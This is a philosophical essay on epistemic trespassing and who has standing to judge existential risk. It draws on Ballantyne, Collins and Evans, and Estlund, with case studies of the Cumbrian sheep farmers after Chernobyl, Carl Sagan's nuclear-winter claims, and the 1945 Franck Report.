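# Epistemic Trespass and Standing to Speak on Existential Risk

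## What trespassing is and what it means to have standing

Epistemic trespassing is judging a matter outside one's own field without the evidence or skills that the matter requires. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named the practice. It is hard to avoid when judging existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or that its future is permanently and drastically curtailed. Studying that risk draws on nuclear physics, virology, computer science, history, economics and ethics. No single profession covers them all, so almost anyone who assesses the risk is an outsider to some part of it. Since 1945, physicists, survivors of atomic bombing, people living near laboratories, forecasters and ordinary citizens have all claimed a right to be heard, on quite different grounds.

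Suppose a government must say whether to allow research that might, by accident, kill everyone. That looks like one question, but it contains at least four:

- How likely is the disaster?
- How bad would it be?
- What level of risk is acceptable?
- Who should decide?

Likelihood is mostly a matter of evidence. Severity depends partly on facts, such as how many people would die and whether the survivors could rebuild, and partly on the ethical question of how much weight to give generations who would never be born. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks by their severity, as those that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom called such risks endurable, though not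 necessarily acceptable.

Acceptable risk is the level of risk at which going ahead is permissible, and setting it is partly a value judgment. Two people can agree that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and still disagree about running it, because one expects it to lead to a cure for a disease and the other thinks no cure is worth that chance. Who should decide is a separate question, which people can settle before anyone has made an estimate.

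The coronavirus pandemic was a smaller example of the same split. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022) point out in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy* that epidemiologists know more than most people about how a virus spreads, but have no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths against economic costs and civil liberties. When crowds gathered to demonstrate, epidemiologists saw potential super-spreader events that the authorities should have prohibited, legal experts saw people exercising fundamental rights, and some political scientists saw a valuable form of democratic participation. Each group could be right about its own part of the problem without having answered the whole question.

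### Fields, experts and trespassers

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines a field as a set of questions, which can be far narrower than a university discipline. Someone is an expert in a field at a given time only if they have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. The definition does not require degrees or job titles, which are social markers, and it does not require being right. Isaac Newton held many mistaken views about physics but was still an expert in the physics of his day, because he had the evidence then available and knew how to handle it. A lay person has no specialist training in the matter at hand, but may reasonably believe an answer on an expert's word.

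Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. One of his examples is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to explain. A question can be hybridized even if only one profession is working on it, so even careful people can trespass without noticing. A virologist who estimates the chance that a laboratory pathogen causes a pandemic, for example, also needs to know how often laboratory staff make mistakes and how quickly health authorities respond.

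Ballantyne's best-known trespasser is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the doses and concluded that they did neither. Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science, and vitamin manufacturers, who were making fortunes from supplements, funded his campaign against them. He was a skilled chemist, but he lacked what a medical researcher needs to judge a treatment, and his reputation made his error more harmful to others.

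Pauling's second prize was for his peace campaign. Whether states should have atomic weapons is no more a question of chemistry than how to treat colds, yet Ballantyne does not list the campaign among Pauling's trespasses. One plausible reason is that much of it concerned which risks are tolerable, and a chemist may speak about that like any other citizen. The charge of trespass fits best when evidence could settle a question and the speaker lacks the means to weigh that evidence. In such cases, Ballantyne argues, trespassers should usually lower their confidence.

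Trespassers rely on their own judgment where they have no basis for doing so, which is different from relying on someone else's expertise. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, assumes that a person who reaches a conclusion by accepting another's testimony has not judged the matter in the sense that trespassing requires.

### Four kinds of standing

Standing, in the broad sense, is a claim that others ought to recognize when a matter is discussed or decided. People who demand a hearing on existential risk appeal to at least four grounds.

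| Kind of standing | Ground of the claim | Where it seems to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The speaker has relevant evidence and the skill to weigh it, and so ought to be believed | How likely the disaster is, and the factual side of how bad it would be |
| Experiential | The speaker has lived through something relevant, and so ought to be heard | Mainly how bad it would be |
| Stake-based | The speaker would bear the consequences, and so ought to have a say | What risk is acceptable, and who should decide |
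| Legal | The speaker has the right to bring a claim before a court | Who should decide, where a court is one of the deciders |

The last column is a first approximation. Someone who has survived a nuclear explosion can describe what it does to a city and its people in a way that no casualty table can. Their account is direct evidence of severity but is of little help in estimating the chance of another war. Someone who lives beside a laboratory has a stake in its safety, but living there does not show them how well its filters work.

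Two of the categories are also hard to apply to existential risk. If a disaster would kill everyone, then everyone has a stake, so having a stake doesn't narrow down who should decide. In US federal courts, legal standing requires an actual or imminent injury, which is hard for anyone to show when a catastrophe is improbable and has not happened.

### Expertise without certificates

Experience can sometimes make someone an expert as well as a witness. The standard example comes from the sheep farms of Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It gave assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks,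 it extended the ban indefinitely.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) and traced what had gone wrong. The official predictions rested on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically and keep it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where the caesium stayed mobile, plant roots took it up, and the lambs went on eating it. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

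The farmers knew about sheep, though they had not worked out the chemistry of caesium in peat. To test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination, scientists spread it on hillside plots in different concentrations and fenced sheep into each plot. The farmers warned that the sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Any hill farmer could have told them that the valleys had very little grass, and that using it up would also damage the next year's breeding.

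In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They argue that the farmers were experts without certificates, and that the dispute was between two groups of specialists. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to hold an informed conversation with its practitioners. The farmers had contributory expertise about hill sheep, but they lacked the interactional expertise to make radiation scientists listen, and the scientists made little effort to acquire any in hill farming. AIDS activists in San Francisco faced a similar barrier in the debate over how to test treatments, and were able to join it once they had learned the language of the science.

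This account counts more people as experts, but it also limits who qualifies. Experience counts only where it has produced a specialist skill, and Collins and Evans note that years of lying in bed in the morning do not make anyone an expert at it. They also argue that general scientific training gives scientists no special standing, and that outside their own specialism they should have the same place in a technical decision as any other citizen. This position is close to Ballantyne's, although the two accounts start from different problems.

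They separate expertise from stake with a thought experiment. In it, a group of London financiers buys the Cumbrian farms as a weekend resort just before the Chernobyl accident and keeps the farmers on as managers. The financiers now own the sheep and stand to lose money, so much of the stakeholders' claim immediately passes to them, but the farmers still have all the knowledge of sheep. An owner can also send a solicitor to represent their interests, whereas nobody can exercise a skill by proxy.

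The farmers' other main belief is harder to classify. Many suspected that the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had been followed by decades of secrecy. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from there, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were outsiders on isotope ratios, and those who were sure that Sellafield was to blame had gone beyond their evidence. But they had good reason to distrust official certainty, because they had watched the same authorities be confidently wrong twice in one summer. Experience of an institution's record can justify doubting its experts' claims, even when it doesn't show what the right answer is.

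Wynne (2008) wrote that several critics, including Collins and Evans, shared important misconceptions about his work. He asked whether disputes like the one in this case are about knowledge and expertise at all, or about public concerns and meanings. That question matters for existential risk. If people object to a laboratory because they do not want that kind of research done in their name, sorting them into experts and non-experts on its safety does not address their objection.

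### Knowing best and having authority

Even if we could sort experts perfectly, we would still need to settle who should decide. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) says that people commit the "expert/boss fallacy" when they infer that those who know what should be done are entitled to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

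Estlund argues that the inference from expertise to political power is missing a premise. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he considers the obvious candidate, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. On that premise, if Catholics were right about what the law should be, they would be entitled to coerce everyone else. Few people would accept that, and the inference is no better for economists. Estlund proposes instead that a claim to expertise can justify political power only if the claim is acceptable across a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones. Objections from an ordinary person who doubts the experts therefore count, although those from the crazy or the vicious do not.

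The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was arguing against, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that the test of general acceptability comes close to a circular defense of democracy. Caplan's first point has force, and Estlund himself concedes that fairness alone cannot explain why democratic decisions bind people, since a coin toss is also fair and nobody would obey one on matters of law. Estlund answers that a democratic procedure must tend to reach correct decisions more often than chance would, and must be the best at this among the procedures that reasonable people could accept. Knowledge therefore still matters a great deal as an input to the procedure, but it does not entitle those who have it to command.

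Other philosophers resist rule by experts for different reasons. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, observes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which there is no sufficiently robust expertise. *Authority and Expertise* defends a narrower condition, that an expert's authority must make up for the unreliability of the person subject to it, and fails if obeying the expert brings back very similar problems. Both points matter a great deal when the danger is human extinction, because there are no past cases against which to check anyone's judgment. An ignorant decision could kill everyone, which is a reason to want the best-informed people in charge, but it also gives everyone a legitimate interest in the decision.

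### Investigating, asserting and voting

Arguments about who may speak often fail to distinguish three acts: investigating a question, asserting an answer to it, and voting on what to do. Ballantyne allows that people may investigate matters beyond their competence even when they ought not to hold confident opinions about them. Otherwise nobody could enter a new field. Asserting an answer is more demanding because listeners may rely on it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken, whose work Satta discusses, proposes that experts who speak outside their field should say so whenever an audience could mistake their words for expert testimony.

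Satta describes a Texas trial that contained all three acts. In 1988 a prisoner named Curtis Weeks, who had HIV, spat in a guard's face while trying to escape, and the state prosecuted him for attempted murder. Texas law required that the act could have caused death, but saliva does not transmit HIV. One prosecution expert was an orthopaedic surgeon with no formal training in infectious diseases who had begun researching AIDS on her own. Her research was fine, but she went wrong when she told the jury, as an expert, that there were documented cases of transmission through saliva. A psychologist with no medical training testified to about ten such cases. For the defence, a professor who ran a research programme on HIV infection explained that nobody had shown transmission by saliva and that the virus in saliva is inactive. The jury convicted Weeks, and the appeals court upheld the verdict,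 noting that the jurors had chosen to believe the witnesses who said transmission was possible.

The jurors' authority came from the procedure that selected them, so they did not need to be virologists to vote. Estlund uses juries as his model of a body whose verdicts can bind people even when the verdicts are wrong. But he also holds that a verdict would not be binding if trials were no better than chance at finding the guilty, so the jurors' authority depends partly on the quality of the testimony they hear. The same holds for a town voting on a laboratory. Its residents need no qualification in biology to vote, but a resident who tells the neighbours that a leak is impossible needs evidence for that claim, and so does a biologist who tells them that they ought to accept the remaining risk.

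## When experts may judge outside their own field

According to Ballantyne, an expert who takes up a question spanning two fields may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to interpret that evidence, or both. A physicist who handles statistics well but has never seen the records of laboratory accidents lacks only evidence. If a colleague then hands the physicist pathology reports, the physicist has evidence but can't interpret it.

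Experts often end up judging outside their own field without changing what they work on. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will with conceptual analysis and thought experiments. Then scientists claimed to have found unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and psychologists began testing the intuitions the thought experiments relied on. A philosopher who kept working the old way was now answering a question that involved brain science.

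### Why noticing it is a reason for doubt

Ballantyne's argument addresses experts who realize where they stand. Such a person could reason as follows:

1. I believe that *p* is the right answer to this question.
2. The question also needs evidence or skills from another field, where I am at best a novice.
3. So I reached my belief without some of what a reliable or responsible judgment requires.
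4. So I have a reason to be less confident in *p*, unless I have grounds for thinking that I broke no rule of good judgment.

These steps supply what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which concerns how someone came to hold a belief. They do not bear directly on whether *p* is true.

Step 3 is the most open to challenge. A mechanic might know two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the slow one. An expert might likewise say that one field's methods are good enough on their own. Ballantyne replies that anyone who recognizes a question as hybridized already has reason to doubt this. This reply works well when each field supplies a different part of the answer, but it is weaker when two fields offer separate ways to reach the same answer. For example, a geochemist can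 date a layer of volcanic ash by radioactive decay without being able to read the fossils around it.

Ballantyne also leaves open how far confidence should fall, so someone who drops from 95% to 90% has arguably complied.

One respectable way to avoid trespassing is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when scientists announced that free will was an illusion. Another is to retreat to a narrower question that one's own field can handle, although that question may turn out to be hybridized too. Ballantyne mentions in a footnote that experts can also speak conditionally, which matters a good deal for catastrophic risks. A climate modeller who says "If this much smoke reaches the stratosphere, the ground will cool by this much" makes no claim about how cities burn.

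### Three defences

Experts who want to keep their confidence without doing any of this might defend it by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Sometimes that is true, and nobody has to master astrology before dismissing a horoscope. But the evidence from a serious field is usually mixed, and outsiders find it much easier to dismiss a field than to tell whether it deserves dismissal. Many philosophers from other subfields have told Ballantyne, an epistemologist, that one of epistemology's best-known problems was a complete waste of time. Condemning a field fairly may take so much study that the critic is no longer an outsider.

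Experts judging outside their own field might instead say that their evidence settles the matter, but then they owe an explanation of why others still disagree. Conclusive evidence is rare on unresolved questions that span several fields, so experts who think they have it should question whether it is as strong as it looks.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills transfer, so someone trained to think rigorously about one subject can think rigorously about another. He tests this against a century of psychological research. In a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light and makes a target appear to be somewhere it isn't. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys adjusted in fewer shots than the others. Their knowledge transferred, but only to another underwater target, in the same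 place and shortly afterwards.

Skills transfer less well between less similar settings. Brazilian children who did sums accurately while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People also apply skills where they don't fit. Roughly three-quarters of a group of middle-school pupils gave a number when asked the age of a ship's captain who has 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. One pupil had added the animals together, believing that was how to solve such problems.

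Most of these subjects were children or people solving puzzles, so applying the results to Nobel laureates is a large extrapolation. Samuel Wineburg's 1991 study is probably the most relevant, because it tested professionals. Wineburg gave historians and high-school students a set of inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other periods and places, and then the students. The non-specialist historians' habit of asking who wrote a document, and why, was useful outside their field, but it did not make up for what they didn't know about the American Revolution.

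Ballantyne draws two cautions from this work. First, trespassers seldom have a track record in the new field, and a record in their own field is a poor substitute. A classical pianist who claims to play bebop should demonstrate it by playing some. Second, trespassers lack background knowledge. Advice such as "consider alternative explanations" is hard for novices to follow because they don't know which alternatives are plausible. Even when skills transfer, the expert still has to gather the evidence. Experts can reasonably expect their skills to transfer when they know in advance that two problems share a deep structure.

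Few trespassers will recognize that any of this applies to them. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who know little about a subject also tend not to realize how little they know, because judging their own answers takes the same knowledge as producing them.

### Company on the road

Ballantyne allows experts to investigate anything they like, and he suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions. He counts nuclear arms control among the problems that no single field can handle. He thinks experts should trespass only in collaboration with people from the other field, who supply evidence, test the expert's answer and object when it sounds wrong. This gives the expert something like an easement, which in property law is a right to cross someone else's land.

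This helps only if the colleague represents the field fairly. An outsider can't easily tell whether a friendly epidemiologist speaks for epidemiology or for a small faction of it. Ballantyne acknowledges this difficulty but doesn't solve it.

He also confines the argument to scholars and researchers, which leaves out most of the people who will ever hold a view about human extinction. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, do count untrained people who claim knowledge they lack as trespassers. They describe research in which the people most dismissive of scientists' competence overwhelmingly lacked basic knowledge of how the scientific method limits what scientists can conclude. That is a reason to discount some lay criticism of experts' factual claims, but it has no bearing on whether lay people may refuse a risk.

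### The harm to listeners

Pauling never lowered his confidence, because he never thought he had strayed. An argument addressed to people who notice their trespass therefore has trouble with Pauling, its own best example. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, uses this problem to test accounts of trespassing. Any account should explain what trespassers do wrong even if they never admit to trespassing, why their expertise matters, and why some trespasses are worse than others. DiPaolo argues that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of novices. Listeners have good reason to trust a celebrated chemist about chemistry, but they can't easily tell when the chemist is speaking about something else.

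On this view, an engineer who talks about politics at a family dinner does little harm, since nobody at the table takes an engineering degree as a reason to agree. The same engineer can do more harm on television with the degree displayed on screen, because viewers may take it as one. DiPaolo's account seems better suited than Ballantyne's to public warnings of catastrophe, where most of the damage comes from what audiences believe. It is less useful for cases where an expert trespasses in private and then makes a bad decision.

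Mikkel Gerken's *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) also concentrates on what experts tell others, in this case what scientists tell their collaborators about matters outside the speaker's specialism. Collaboration is a remedy for trespass, but it also creates new occasions for it, because a colleague from another discipline is also a novice and may not know where the speaker's competence ends.

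Gerken recommends a disclaimer for public settings, but Satta considers this insufficient in court. Courts admit expert witnesses only because of their expertise, and everyone present expects them to keep to it, so they should not make claims outside their field that normally only a qualified expert could offer. A disclaimer may also fail outside court, because if a Nobel laureate says "I'm no virologist, but", the headline will probably still mention the Nobel Prize.

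### Neighbours, guardrails and squatters

Other replies question whether crossing into another field is suspect at all. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, points out that expert fields are related in complicated ways, and that people in closely related fields have insight into each other's work. Hospitals depend on this insight. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the haematologist in charge of the case rejects the advice because the patient can't get enough food to recover from one. The haematologist can overrule the oncologist without claiming to know more about cancer. Knowledge of the whole patient and a shared grounding in medicine justify the decision.

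If many fields are neighbours in this sense, then crossing between them is justified more often than Ballantyne allows, and we should not presume that people who do it are at fault. He could accept most of this, because his definition of an expert already ignores job titles. But he starts by doubting everyone who crosses, whereas the neighbourly view starts with how much the two fields overlap on the particular problem. For existential risk the overlap is often small. No team has experience with the end of civilization comparable to that of a hospital team, which has treated thousands of patients together and seen what happened to them.

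In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley also think that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but they say this is not enough to justify the trespass. Trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the shape of a field's debates very seriously and being cautious about dissent. Levy and Varley call these limits guardrails. Recognizing them takes mostly practical know-how that comes from long experience in a field, and trespassers almost always lack it. This explains, as the other accounts do not, why a clever outsider can read all the right papers and still not know which ones insiders no longer believe.

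The economics writer Noah Smith is less patient with the idea. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he asks who drew the boundaries between fields. Ballantyne lists the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Dawkins had by then written about religion for at least a decade, and Smith sees no reason why philosophers should own the subject when clergy and sociologists also have claims to it. Several readers told Smith that scholars of religious studies regard philosophers of religion as the trespassers. Communities of experts mostly certify themselves, and a group can control a subject without having the knowledge it claims. Smith calls this squatting. His examples are string theory and a school of macroeconomics whose members won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to any real economy.

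Smith also complains that Ballantyne considers the harms of trespassing but ignores the benefits. Outsiders bring new ideas. When researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear more comfortable to wear, each group had more novel suggestions for the other groups' gear than for its own. Outsiders can also push people already in a field to improve, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. And they can break a false consensus. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci publicly disputed official advice on masks, and the health authorities later came to agree with her.

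Most of these benefits come from inquiry, which Ballantyne already permits. Somebody still had to judge whether the roofers' ideas were any good. The journalist David Epstein describes a similar case in *Range* (2019), in which a company founded by the drug maker Eli Lilly posted online 21 problems that its chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer, solved just over a third of them. This result depended on chemists being able to check the answers, and nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction in that way. Tufekci is a harder example for Ballantyne, because she asserted a conclusion against the experts and was right. But a list of successful trespassers is little evidence of how often trespassers succeed, and Smith concedes that the same pandemic produced many cranks.

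Smith's question about boundaries is harder to answer. Ballantyne advises anyone tempted to dismiss a field to listen to its apparent experts, but that doesn't help if those experts are squatting. People can also use the label to avoid an argument, and critics have applied it to AI researchers who warn of extinction.

### Whether the public can tell

Satta thinks that judges, lawyers and jurors can often use credentials and track records to tell when an expert is trespassing, at least in moderate and severe cases. But the Texas jury believed the orthopaedic surgeon and the psychologist despite having that information about them.

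*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that lay people are doing something very like trespassing when they use the tests philosophers have proposed for choosing between disagreeing experts. One such test is to look for financial interests, but judging whether one expert's interests are more compromising than another's itself takes expertise.

Watson reaches a similar conclusion from a dispute about vaccines. In September 2021 the committee advising the British government on vaccination declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, citing uncertainty about a possible side effect on the heart. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. The British government authorized them a few days after the committee's decision, having also considered missed schooling and mental health. Watson argues that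 the committee and the American agency disagreed about the same medical question, and that while experts of equal standing disagree, everyone else should suspend judgment. Letting non-experts break the tie would make no sense. The committee and the government did not contradict each other, because they were answering different questions.

In *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) take the opposing view, arguing that on matters affecting the public, nobody has expert authority unless they are trusted as an expert. Lay people can't check what experts tell them, so they must rely on signs of trustworthiness, including candour about uncertainty, disagreement and values. Calling a vaccine safe enough involves a value judgment, and experts who present that judgment as pure science risk losing their authority.

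Watson answers that trust adds nothing to the evidence. Even if a reader of old medical books found the defenders of miasma theory, which held that bad air causes disease, humbler and more honest than the defenders of germ theory, germs would still cause disease. Openness can also backfire. When somebody released climate scientists' private emails, many people mistook ordinary scientific talk for fraud. In 1995, environmental groups pressed Shell to dismantle a disused oil platform, the Brent Spar, on land, although later analysis showed that sinking it would have done less environmental damage.

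This disagreement is partly about the word "authority", which Giubilini and colleagues define as the extent to which people trust experts and Watson uses to mean the extent to which they should. Watson has the better case on the factual question. But some people may have objected to the Brent Spar plan because they did not want the sea used as a dump at all, and an analysis of environmental damage doesn't address that objection. Watson accepts this point in medicine, where a patient may reasonably value six months with the grandchildren above relief from pain.

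Suspending judgment is difficult when a decision can't wait. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields have different duties in a crisis like the coronavirus pandemic than on settled scientific questions. Conduct that would be irresponsible on a settled question, such as vaccination in general, may be obligatory in a crisis. Existential risks are more like the pandemic than like settled questions.

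### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan, then famous for the television series *Cosmos*, wrote in the Sunday magazine *Parade* that a nuclear war could plunge much of the Earth into cold and darkness. That December, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the technical paper behind the article in *Science* and named the effect nuclear winter. The paper built on work by Paul Crutzen and John Birks the year before, and proposed that soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight before it reached the ground.

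To say whether this would happen, and how bad it would be, takes at least the following:

- military strategy, to say how many warheads would explode and over what targets
- weapons physics and fire science, to say what would catch fire and how much soot it would give off
- cloud physics, to say how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out
- radiation physics, to say how much sunlight the remaining particles would block
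- climatology, to say how winds would spread the smoke and how far the oceans would soften the cooling
- agronomy, ecology and economics, to say who would starve

Sagan was an expert in the fourth of these. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in November 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the spacecraft's instruments showed that the dust had warmed the air and cooled the ground. Sagan, Toon and Pollack worked out the properties of the dust particles. They also applied similar physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and the 1983 paper used models developed to study those eruptions.

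The transfer defence holds up well on this part of the question. The same equations describe how dust on Mars and soot on Earth block sunlight, which is the shared deep structure Ballantyne asks for, and the volcanic work provided a step in between. But Mars has no rain, oceans or cities, so nothing Sagan had learned from studying Mars could show how much of Chicago would burn or how soon rain would clear the smoke. The other two defences were not available either, because fire science was plainly relevant and the group's evidence was far from conclusive.

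The climate claims of 1983 nonetheless had fairly good safeguards against error. Sagan's four co-authors between them knew a good deal about particles, atmospheres and nuclear explosions, and the group presented its results to a meeting of about 100 scientists before publishing. For several war scenarios of a few thousand megatons, the group calculated that average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between -15 and -25°C. It described these results as necessarily imprecise. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no oceans to supply heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model with oceans gave much milder cooling, nearer to a nuclear autumn. In 1990 the original five also published smaller estimates of the cooling, though still large enough to ruin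 harvests.

Sagan's policy conclusions went further. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war might set off a climatic catastrophe, and argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it. The threshold depended on the weakest parts of the model, those about targets and fires. The recommendation also needed an argument about deterrence, because smaller arsenals could conceivably make a first strike more tempting, and his work on Mars had not prepared him to judge that. But Sagan also argued that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions, since it would also prevent some 500 trillion future lives. That is a moral claim resting on simple arithmetic, and an astronomer has the same right to make it as anyone else.

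Sagan's forecast about Kuwait is the clearest failure. In January 1991, as Iraq threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. On the television programme *Nightline*, the physicist Fred Singer replied that it would stay low and rain out within days. Viewers saw two scientists with good credentials contradict each other, and would have done well to follow Watson's advice to suspend judgment. Iraqi forces later ignited more than 600 wells. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through the smoke that spring, reported in *Science* in 1992 that it absorbed about three-quarters of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf region but probably had no significant global effect. The fires had given off fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black and did not rise high or last long.

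All four reasons concern what a fire puts into the air and what happens to it there, not how particles block light, which was the part Sagan knew best. This is roughly where Ballantyne's scheme would predict an error. But Crutzen and Turco voiced similar fears that month, so Sagan's training as an astronomer can't be the whole explanation. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes and admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

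The Kuwait oil fires did not refute nuclear winter, because scattered fires in a desert are unlike a burning city. Smoke can also climb, as it did after large forest fires in British Columbia in 2017, when sunlight heated the soot and lifted the smoke from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months. Climate modellers now largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would be disastrous. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that 150 million tonnes of it would cool the Earth's surface by an average of 7 to 8°C for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people.

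These results hold only under a condition that researchers dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to change the climate much. Robock and colleagues objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel. In 2020 a team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on how densely the burning areas were packed with fuel. A 2025 study by the US National Academies reported large gaps in knowledge along the chain from explosion to famine, including how modern cities would burn. The United Nations General Assembly has set up a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. Its remit calls for members from fields as different as radiation studies, climate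 science, agriculture, medicine and economics.

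## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1958

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were the first people to ask for a say over nuclear weapons on the basis of their expertise. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the American bomb was ready, and some of them began to doubt that the United States should use it on Japan. They had already used physics to satisfy themselves that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but most of them knew that whether to destroy a city was a different sort of question.

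### Two reports with the same disclaimer

Some of the strongest doubts arose in Chicago, where the project's Metallurgical Laboratory worked on producing plutonium. On 11 June a committee of seven of its scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report for the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They asked to be heard as a small group of citizens who happened to know of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They thought this knowledge obliged them to suggest what to do.

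The Franck Report's suggestions went well beyond physics. It argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. The country couldn't count on cornering the world's uranium either, since Russia covered a fifth of the Earth's land and probably had some. A larger stock of bombs would not save crowded American cities from a surprise attack. The remaining options were to scatter the nation's industry and people across the countryside or to seek international control, and other countries' willingness to accept control might depend on how they first learned of the bomb. An unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement required or, if no agreement was possible, start an arms race sooner than necessary. Franck and colleagues preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives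 of the United Nations, though if agreement was impossible, even that might come too soon.

Five days later four physicists gave the opposite advice. Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that other scientists were divided, that the panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph they wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. They also wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it.

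The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. According to the official history published by the US Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI), the committee decided that the military should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

Both groups disclaimed authority over policy and then recommended one. The disclaimers may well have been sincere, but they did not help officials choose between the two reports. Each recommendation also depended on a judgment outside the expertise the group claimed. The panel's physicists could say what a test explosion would look like, but predicting whether the sight of it would sway the Japanese cabinet required knowledge of Japanese politics. Franck's committee was no better qualified to predict how Moscow would react to a surprise attack on Japan.

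The Franck committee's forecast about other nations was more accurate than one of its technical estimates, the opposite of what its disclaimer would lead one to expect. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its first bomb in August 1949. The committee also expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the first test, five weeks after the report, was roughly that powerful. Another laboratory, Los Alamos, was responsible for bomb design, so the Chicago scientists were partly outside their own work even on this technical question.

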